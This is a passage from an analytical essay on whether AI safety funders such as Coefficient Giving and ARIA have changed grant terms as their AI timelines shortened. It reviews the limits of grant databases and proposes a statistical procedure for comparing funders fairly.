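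Published calls for proposals won't fill much of this gap. Coefficient Giving has moved staff away from its AI governance call. According to the copy of the call on Granted AI, a grant-search site, those staff would look for important gaps themselves. Grants made this way need not follow the terms of any call.

### Flexibility without a short contract

Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit, received the largest AI safety grant in Coefficient Giving's history in July 2026, a month after it was founded. Resolution has no earlier grant of its own to compare with this one. Its founders came from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project and from Timaeus, a smaller research group that started in 2023 with $143,000 from donors on Manifund (Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*).

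Neither the funder nor Resolution has published how long the grant is meant to last. The $160 million would provide $80 million a year over two years, or $32 million a year over five. But Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the base grant is only $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the research needs.

Conditions like these give a funder some of the freedom of a short contract. Resolution can plan around the first $108 million, while Coefficient Giving keeps some control over the last third. A database that records only amounts and dates would show a large commitment but not the conditions that make it flexible.

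The conditional funding probably does not reflect the change in timelines, because Open Philanthropy had used a similar arrangement before. It gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, £4 million over three years and promised up to £3 million more to match what the think tank raised elsewhere. Over two fifths of the possible total was therefore conditional, a larger share than for Resolution.

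### Spending rose, but not only on AI

Total spending changed far more than grant terms. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Models of when to spend predict an increase when timelines shorten, so these figures fit Oehlsen's account.

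Commitments may overstate the growth in annual support if multi-year grants count in full in the year of the decision. For example, if the average term was two years in 2025 and two and a half in 2026, commitments of $351 million in 2025 would provide about $176 million a year, and commitments of $1 billion in 2026 would provide about $400 million. Annual support would have grown by a factor of 2.3, compared with 2.8 for commitments.

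The funder's other programmes offer a rough check on whether AI timelines caused the increase. If timelines did, spending on AI should have grown much faster than spending on causes where they matter less. In 2025, commitments to AI safety more than doubled, while Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by a little over half.

The pattern no longer holds in 2026. On 23 July, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, the funder announced $1 billion for programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities in global health. The previous December it had committed $175 million for the year, so the new figure was almost six times the original. Later that summer it announced its largest grant in any field, $276 million for malaria bed nets, funded jointly with GiveWell. Farm animal welfare was also getting significantly more money.

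In an explanation that EA Funds quotes, Coefficient Giving calls the GiveWell increase a "one-off surge" and says the main reason is that it expects Good Ventures and other funders to give more in future. Spending now would create organisations that those funders could support later. The explanation does not mention AI timelines, but Oehlsen makes the same argument for AI safety, alongside one based on timelines. Expected future funding could therefore explain growth in all these programmes, whereas shorter timelines most naturally explain growth in AI.

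The comparison is imperfect because AI timelines could also affect global health giving. A donor who thinks money will soon lose its usefulness has reason to buy bed nets sooner. Coefficient Giving has also opened a $10 million to $30 million call on global health in an era of transformative AI, though this is small next to the $1 billion. Biosecurity is even less independent of AI safety, because Oehlsen leads both and advanced AI may make biological weapons easier to develop. Biosecurity commitments rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, nearly the same growth rate as in AI safety.

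### When AI progress makes donors richer

Rapid AI progress can shorten a funder's timelines and increase its donors' wealth at the same time. Oehlsen gave AI companies' revenue growth as a reason for her shorter timelines, and that growth also raises the value of the shares that existing and future donors own in those companies. EA Funds cites Ransohoff's estimate that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. Stan's September article described this money as unavailable until AI companies go public.

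Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, reports that Anthropic has since done so. Chen also suspects that existing funders such as Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth invested in AI. If so, a funder could spend the same share of its capital every year and still give far more when AI companies do well. To find the effect of timelines, an outsider would need to compare spending with the donors' wealth, not just with the previous year's spending.

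A fall in AI share prices might not separate the two causes either. Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's AI model Claude and would have guessed higher, if anything. Such a crash would make some donors poorer, but it would probably also persuade many people that transformative AI was further away, so grants would shrink under both explanations.

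### Speed of decision as another measure

The time between a funder's first conversation with an applicant and its decision might be a better sign of urgency than the length of the contract. In the constant-hazard model, delaying a project by $d$ years multiplies its chance of paying off before transformative AI arrives by

$$2^{-d/m}$$

with $m$ again the median timeline. A six-month delay therefore costs a funder with a three-year median about 11% of the project's expected value, but costs one with a twenty-year median only 1.7%. The first funder should be willing to pay over six times as much to avoid the delay, in money or in mistakes.

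Coefficient Giving has moved quickly on some recent grants. Resolution says the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The funder took 12 days to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Oehlsen also describes shorter investigations and fewer steps before approval, particularly for grants that are clearly good enough.

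These are two selected examples, though, and there are no comparable figures for earlier years. The funder says it has been trying to speed up grantmaking in all its programmes, so urgency about AI can't be the only cause. Staff shortages also encourage faster decisions, because shorter investigations let each grantmaker handle more grants. Grant databases rarely include the date of the first conversation, so outsiders can currently collect little more than anecdotes about decision time. It would be a useful measure if funders published it for every application, including rejected ones.

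### Several horizons in one organisation

Claire Zabel leads Coefficient Giving's AI Short Timelines Special Projects team (*Claire Zabel*, Coefficient Giving), which finds and carries out projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon. The funder's other AI teams hedge across timelines. Such a team may support an interpretability laboratory for three years because the work would be valuable if AI progress slowed, even if the team's staff think a slowdown is unlikely.

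The average grant term across all the teams could therefore rise even if the short-timelines team shortens its own. Suppose that team, the only one whose job is to plan for an early arrival, controls 10% of the money and cuts its average term from two years to one. If the other teams lengthen theirs from 2 years to 2.2, the overall average rises to about 2.1 years, and the funder as a whole looks more patient.

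Separating the teams would help, but this is hard to do from copies of the grant descriptions. Longterm Wiki's entries for the Alignment Research Center and FAR.AI are both labelled "Navigating Transformative AI", the name of a broad programme, and neither identifies a team with a particular timeline.

### When slow work becomes faster

Shorter timelines should make a funder avoid slow work such as training new researchers, unless that work also gets faster. Kairos's experience suggests that it may. When Kairos started in 2024, it estimated that its most promising participants took one to three years to begin having an impact. It worried that this would be too slow if transformative AI came soon, and considered redirecting much of its work. By 2026 its estimate had fallen to between five and nine months. Kairos thinks this is mainly because people felt more urgency and were more willing to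 leave university or a well-paid job.

Suppose a funder's median timeline falls from six years to three, while the time training takes to produce results falls from two years to seven months. The chance that the training produces results in time rises from 79% to 87%. This funder should favor training more, even though its timeline has halved.

Kairos has an interest in this conclusion because it runs the training, and the estimate covers only its best participants. But Resolution makes a related argument that AI systems can now help speed up theoretical research. If both are right, an outsider who classifies all training and theory as slow will overestimate how long the funder is prepared to wait. The outsider has to re-estimate the payoff lag for the period when the funder made the grant.

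### A second funder changes its mind

ARIA, the British agency for ambitious research, changed its plans for similar reasons in late 2025. Its Safeguarded AI programme was developing mathematical methods for proving that AI systems and their products are safe. ARIA had planned to fund a specialised team to develop AI that could use these methods, but it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that several new models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and that he now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the necessary capabilities anyway.

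Dalrymple also cited "shorter timelines to societal change from AI" as a reason to have an impact sooner. ARIA turned towards software security, where researchers can test their ideas faster than they can in physical systems. His leading example was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works correctly.

ARIA redirected money within the programme but did not end it early. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA put the £18 million intended for the cancelled work into its existing work on tools, to broaden that work and deliver it faster. The programme was still due to run until the end of 2027, more than two years after the change of plan. The revised plan also keeps "long-horizon technical bets" on theory and infrastructure, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come after the programme ends.

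Like Coefficient Giving, ARIA therefore changed what it paid for and how fast it wanted results, without obviously shortening its grants. The resemblance is limited, because ARIA was partway through a programme with a planned end and had already made commitments to research teams. Its clearest response to faster AI progress, ending a competition before anyone had won, would also be hard to find in grant records because it produced no grant.

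## What is missing from the data, and how could a fair comparison be built?

Public agencies publish start and end dates for their grants, but most private funders of AI safety research do not. Outsiders have to look for a private grant's length in its title or short description, which often don't state it. The agencies' dates also need careful interpretation, because the same date field can mean different things in different databases.

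### What each database records

NSF's records are the easiest to use. The agency's award database goes back to 1989, and NSF's *Award Search Overview* offers a file of all awards made in each fiscal year. A record can include the award, start and expiration dates, the type of grant, the estimated total and the amount NSF has committed so far. For a continuing grant, the difference between the two amounts shows how much NSF still expects to pay. People who download records automatically have to request the start date, expiration date and estimated total by name, because by default NSF supplies only the award date and the amount committed.

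NIH's RePORTER database has dates for both the budget period and the whole project, but when NIH renews a grant, it extends the project's end date by the length of the renewal. If a four-year grant began in 2019 and NIH renewed it for four years in 2023, the current record shows one project running from 2019 to 2027. An outsider who subtracts those dates gets the total length of support, eight years, instead of the four-year term. NIH publishes weekly and yearly snapshots of the database, so the outsider can find the original term in an older one. Each record covers one fiscal year, so the outsider also has to add up the yearly amounts to get the grant's size.

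UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, publishes about 170,000 projects in a database called Gateway to Research. UKRI's *GtR Data Explained* confirms that every project has a start and an end date. But UKRI's *A guide to Gateway to Research* (2026) defines the end date as the day a project "has ended or will end", so the field mixes actual dates for finished projects with planned dates for current ones. Adding up the amounts can also count some money twice. If a researcher moves to another university, the original record keeps the full commitment and a second record shows the money left at the time of the move, so a £600,000 project that moved with £200,000 unspent would add up to £800,000. The guide's list of funders includes neither AISI nor ARIA, so the database may miss much of Britain's spending on AI safety.

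360Giving, a British charity, maintains a standard format in which funders can publish their grants. According to 360Giving's *Reference*, the format has separate fields for planned and actual dates, which would solve the problem in UKRI's data. But funders have to fill in only ten fields, which include the award date but not the start date, end date or duration. As a result, 360Giving has a duration for only about 36% of grants.

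A private foundation in the United States must file a yearly tax return, Form 990-PF, that lists the recipient, purpose and amount of each grant it paid. A separate list covers grants it has approved for later payment. Neither list has a column for the length of the grant. An outsider can follow a recipient through several years of returns to see how long the payments lasted, but cannot tell three instalments of one grant from three one-year grants unless the foundation explains this in the purpose column.

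Open Philanthropy's published list of grants gave each grant's title, organisation, focus area, amount and date, but not its term. Many of the terms given earlier came from the summary pages that accompanied the list. Coefficient Giving produced these pages for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025, then stopped. This makes it harder to study how AI timelines affect its grants, because the terms might have begun to change when Oehlsen took over its AI work a few months earlier, in about March 2025.

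| Source | Start and end dates | Amount recorded |
|---|---|---|
| NSF award search | Yes | Estimated total, and money committed so far |
| NIH RePORTER | Yes, but renewals move the end date | One fiscal year at a time |
| Gateway to Research | Yes, planned and actual dates mixed | Usually the full commitment |
| 360Giving standard | Optional | Total awarded |
| Form 990-PF | No | Paid that year, or approved for later |
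| Coefficient Giving's grants list | No, but sometimes in a summary | Total, sometimes for several grants together |
| EA Funds database (LTFF) | No, but often in the description | Total |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund's tables | No | Total recommended |

A private foundation can publish grant durations without much difficulty. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Grants Database*, which holds 7,769 grants made since 2004, lists a duration, such as "24 months", alongside the amount and date awarded. The Health Research Alliance, an association of non-profit funders of medical research, includes a start date and either an end date or a duration among the minimum fields for useful award data in its *Data Fields for HRA Analyzer* (2020).

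A finding about grant length can be uninformative if many of the grants have no stated duration. 360Giving's *Grant duration* finds that 77% of British grants from the COVID-19 emergency with a stated duration lasted six months or less. But only 44% had a stated duration, so the share of all the grants that were that short could be anywhere from 34% to 90%.

Annualised sizes have a similar problem. 360Giving converts amounts to yearly figures where it can, so a two-year grant of £20,000 counts as £10,000. If its duration were not reported, the same grant would presumably count as £20,000. A funder that stopped reporting durations could therefore appear to be making larger grants.

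### What funders withhold

The LTFF left 13 grants out of its 2023–24 list entirely, at the grantees' request. They were worth $529,819 in total, according to Zhang and colleagues, or about $41,000 each, compared with about $38,000 each for the other 128. Since they were similar in size to the fund's other grants, they were probably similar in length too. Even if all 13 were long, including them would not raise the six-month median of the coded LTFF sample.

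Another 25 grantees asked for anonymity. Their grants still appear in the fund's public list, so an outsider can include any stated terms in an average. But nobody outside the fund can identify renewals among these grants, because the list doesn't show whether two anonymous grants went to the same person. Suppose a fund renews half its grants and a fifth of its grantees are always anonymous. If an outsider counts every anonymous grant as unrenewed, the measured renewal rate falls from 50% to 40%. Leaving out the anonymous grants is better if the fund renews them about as often as the rest. 360Giving expects funders who use its format to anonymise all grants to individuals, which creates the same problem on a larger scale.

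The grants that Coefficient Giving leaves out of its databases are harder to assess because outsiders do not know how much money they involve. Coefficient Giving says the databases cover the "vast majority" of its grants. In rare cases, it leaves out a grant because publishing it could endanger the recipient's safety or privacy or make the work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal environments.

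Leaving out confidential grants could make the published average term too short or too long. It would be too short if, for example, a funder confidentially gave a policy organisation three years of support so that it could hire staff, and too long if the hidden grant paid for a few months of work on a single bill. If published grants averaged two years, weighted by money, and a tenth of all the money was hidden, the true average would be 1.85 years if the hidden grants averaged six months and 2.2 years if they averaged four years. Hidden grants on this scale could obscure a small change in terms, but not a move from three-year to one-year grants.

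Grantees' reasons for anonymity can also change. Linchuan Zhang, the LTFF report's main author, thought the fund had originally intended anonymity for personal matters and for research too sensitive to publicise. Zhang suspected that some grantees were now requesting it simply because having a grant made public can be a nuisance. If ordinary grantees begin to ask for anonymity, the public record will change even if the fund keeps making the same decisions.

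Publication delays cause the same problem temporarily. Coefficient Giving usually adds a grant to its database within a few months, but it sometimes waits for the recipient to make an announcement. Its earlier policy, described in Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, let a recipient ask for a delay until it had a press release or website ready. New organisations seem more likely than established ones to need that time, so the latest few months of data may contain too few grants to new organisations.

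### Why lists of current grants favour long ones

Suppose a funder makes ten one-year grants and ten three-year grants every year, spread evenly through the year. The average term of its new grants is two years. On any given day, however, ten of the one-year grants are active and thirty of the three-year grants are, because each three-year grant stays on the list three times as long. The average term of the active grants is therefore

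$$\frac{10\times 1+30\times 3}{40}=2.5\text{ years}$$

In general, if a funder makes new grants at a steady rate, and their terms have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its active grants have a mean term of $\mu+\sigma^2/\mu$. The two means are equal only if every grant has the same term. Here the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, which again gives 2.5.

An outsider can make this mistake by using a funder's page of current grantees, or by selecting the projects that Gateway to Research marks as "Active". Selecting recent projects marked as "Closed" causes the opposite error. At the end of 2026, for example, nearly all closed grants that had started since the beginning of 2024 would be one-year grants. Myers and Tham ended their sample in 2012 to avoid this kind of bias.

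Lists of active grants are also slow to show a change in grant length. Suppose the same funder switches to making twenty one-year grants a year. The average term of its new grants immediately falls from two years to one. But after a year, twenty of the old three-year grants are still running alongside twenty new ones, so the average for active grants is still two years. It reaches one year only when the last three-year grant ends, three years after the switch.

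Weighting new grants by money can also give an average of 2.5 years. If every grant pays the same amount per year, a three-year grant is worth three times as much as a one-year grant and so counts three times as heavily. That average is a valid measure of how long the typical dollar lasts, but it should not be compared with another funder's average per grant.

### Grants that have not ended

A grant that is still running may yet be renewed, so counting it as not renewed understates the renewal rate. Suppose a funder makes twenty one-year grants each January and renews half of them when they end. In early December 2026, an outsider who examined the grants made in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would find ten renewals from the first group, ten from the second and none from the third. Dividing 20 renewals by 60 grants gives a renewal rate of 33%, although the true rate is 50%. A funder that made three-year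 grants over the same period would appear to renew nothing, because none of its grants would have ended.

For a single renewal rate, the solution is to count only grants that ended long enough ago for a renewal to have appeared in the database. Support spells need a little more work, because a recipient may have won several renewals and still have a grant running. Medical researchers face this problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They often use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which for grants is

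$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $\hat S(t)$ is the estimated chance that support lasts beyond time $t$. At each time $t_i$ when some recipients' support stops, $n_i$ is the number of recipients whose support is known to have lasted until then, and $d_i$ is the number whose support stops.

Suppose ten researchers each receive a six-month grant. Four stop after the first grant and six receive a second. Two of these second grants are still running when the outsider downloads the data. Of the four researchers whose second grants have ended, one stopped after a year and three received a third grant. The estimated chance of support beyond a year is $0.6\times 0.75=0.45$. If the outsider treated the two unfinished cases as having stopped, the estimate would be 0.30. Leaving those two researchers out would give 0.375, which is still too low because both had already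 won a renewal.

The method assumes that recent recipients have the same prospects as earlier ones. That assumption fails if the funder has recently become stricter, which is a change an outsider might be trying to detect. Grants from before and after a suspected change therefore need separate estimates.

### A procedure for comparing funders

The following procedure would avoid most of these problems. An outsider could carry it out with public data, but a funder's internal records would greatly improve the results.

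1. Fix the sample before looking at any terms. It could contain every AI safety grant that the chosen funders awarded from 2022 to 2025, including one-off and exit grants but not contracts. Ending the sample several months before the download allows for late publication. The rule should say whether unpaid awards count, since the LTFF accepted 159 applications in the eleven months to March 2024 but paid 141 grants. Reading titles and abstracts is a safer way to identify AI safety work than relying on funders' subject labels, which UKRI warns against using for trends across funders. UKRI also replaces some abstracts with standard text, so a keyword search alone would miss projects.

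2. Match the grants by recipient type and year. At a minimum, stipends for individuals, university projects, research centres and general support for organisations need separate groups. Suppose two funders both give six-month stipends and two-year projects. If stipends are 80% of the first funder's grants and 20% of the second's, their average terms are 0.8 and 1.7 years. Giving each type the same weight for both funders removes the difference entirely.

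3. Have two people code the terms independently. Each records the planned term at the time of the award, using written rules, and marks whether it came from a date field or a description. For NIH, this means using the original project dates, so that up-front funding has no effect. The coders should then report how often they agreed, allowing for chance, before a third person settles the disagreements.

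4. Report the median by number of grants and by money. The median by money is the term at which half of the total has gone to grants of that length or shorter. If a funder makes ninety one-year grants of $50,000 and ten three-year grants of $1 million, the first median is one year and the second is three. The difference matters because a few grants often dominate: in 360Giving's data, 1.4% of grants account for half the money. Each median should come with the share of grants that have no stated term, and with the range it could take if those grants were all very short or all very long.

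5. Join renewals into support spells. This requires a rule for how long a gap can be before a spell ends, and it is worth trying two, such as three months and twelve. Recipients' names need checking by hand. UKRI's data, for instance, can contain the same person or organisation more than once because its systems lack common identifiers, which would make one long spell look like two short ones. The Kaplan–Meier estimate can then include the spells that have not ended.

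6. Compare changes within funders. For each funder, take the change in the average term of its AI safety grants and subtract the change in its other grants over the same period:

$$\Delta=\left(T^{AI}_{after}-T^{AI}_{before}\right)-\left(T^{other}_{after}-T^{other}_{before}\right)$$

If AI safety grants went from 24 months to 18 while the funder's other grants went from 24 to 22, then $\Delta$ is −4 months. The subtraction removes anything that affected all the funder's grants equally, such as a shortage of cash.

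The coders from the third step could calculate the agreement between them with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on whether a description states a term in 90 cases out of 100, and each finds a term in two thirds of them. Chance alone would produce agreement in about 56 cases, so $\kappa$ is about 0.78. A much lower figure would mean that the coding rules were too vague to support a comparison.

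The same two coders could also estimate each project's payoff lag while reading the descriptions, which would provide an alternative measure with little extra work. They should not know which funder made the grant or when, because they might assume that a funder known for urgency pays for quick work.

### What would count against the proxy

None of this tests the proxy without independent evidence of what funders believe. Dated public statements would help, but a confidential survey would be better. Each year, it could ask the people who approve grants how likely they think transformative AI is to arrive within five, ten and twenty years. Comparing funders would still be difficult because there are so few of them. With ten funders, the correlation between timelines and grant terms would have to be at least 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

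The researchers would also have to predict the direction of the effect in advance. Shorter timelines could make contracts longer or shorter, so a study that counted either result as confirmation would not test the proxy.

If shorter AI timelines are expected to predict shorter grants, the clearest evidence against using grant length as a proxy for timelines would be a group of funders whose median timelines fell from fifteen years to five while the length of their comparable grants stayed the same. It would also count against the proxy if AI safety grants became shorter, but no more so than the same funders' grants for causes that depend less on AI timelines. The proxy would be useless for comparing funders if the differences between them disappeared when grants to the same type of recipient were compared, or if knowing the funders' timelines did not improve predictions of grant length based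 on cash reserves and the share of new recipients.

A failure to find an effect counts against the proxy only if the sample was large enough to detect one. Suppose grant terms have a standard deviation of ten months and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a three-month change. A simple comparison of one funder's grants before and after would need about 175 grants from each period. Subtracting the change in the funder's other grants adds random variation, so that comparison would need about 350 grants of each kind in each period. Coefficient Giving made about 226 AI safety grants in 2025, so two years of its grants would be enough for each period if it published their terms.
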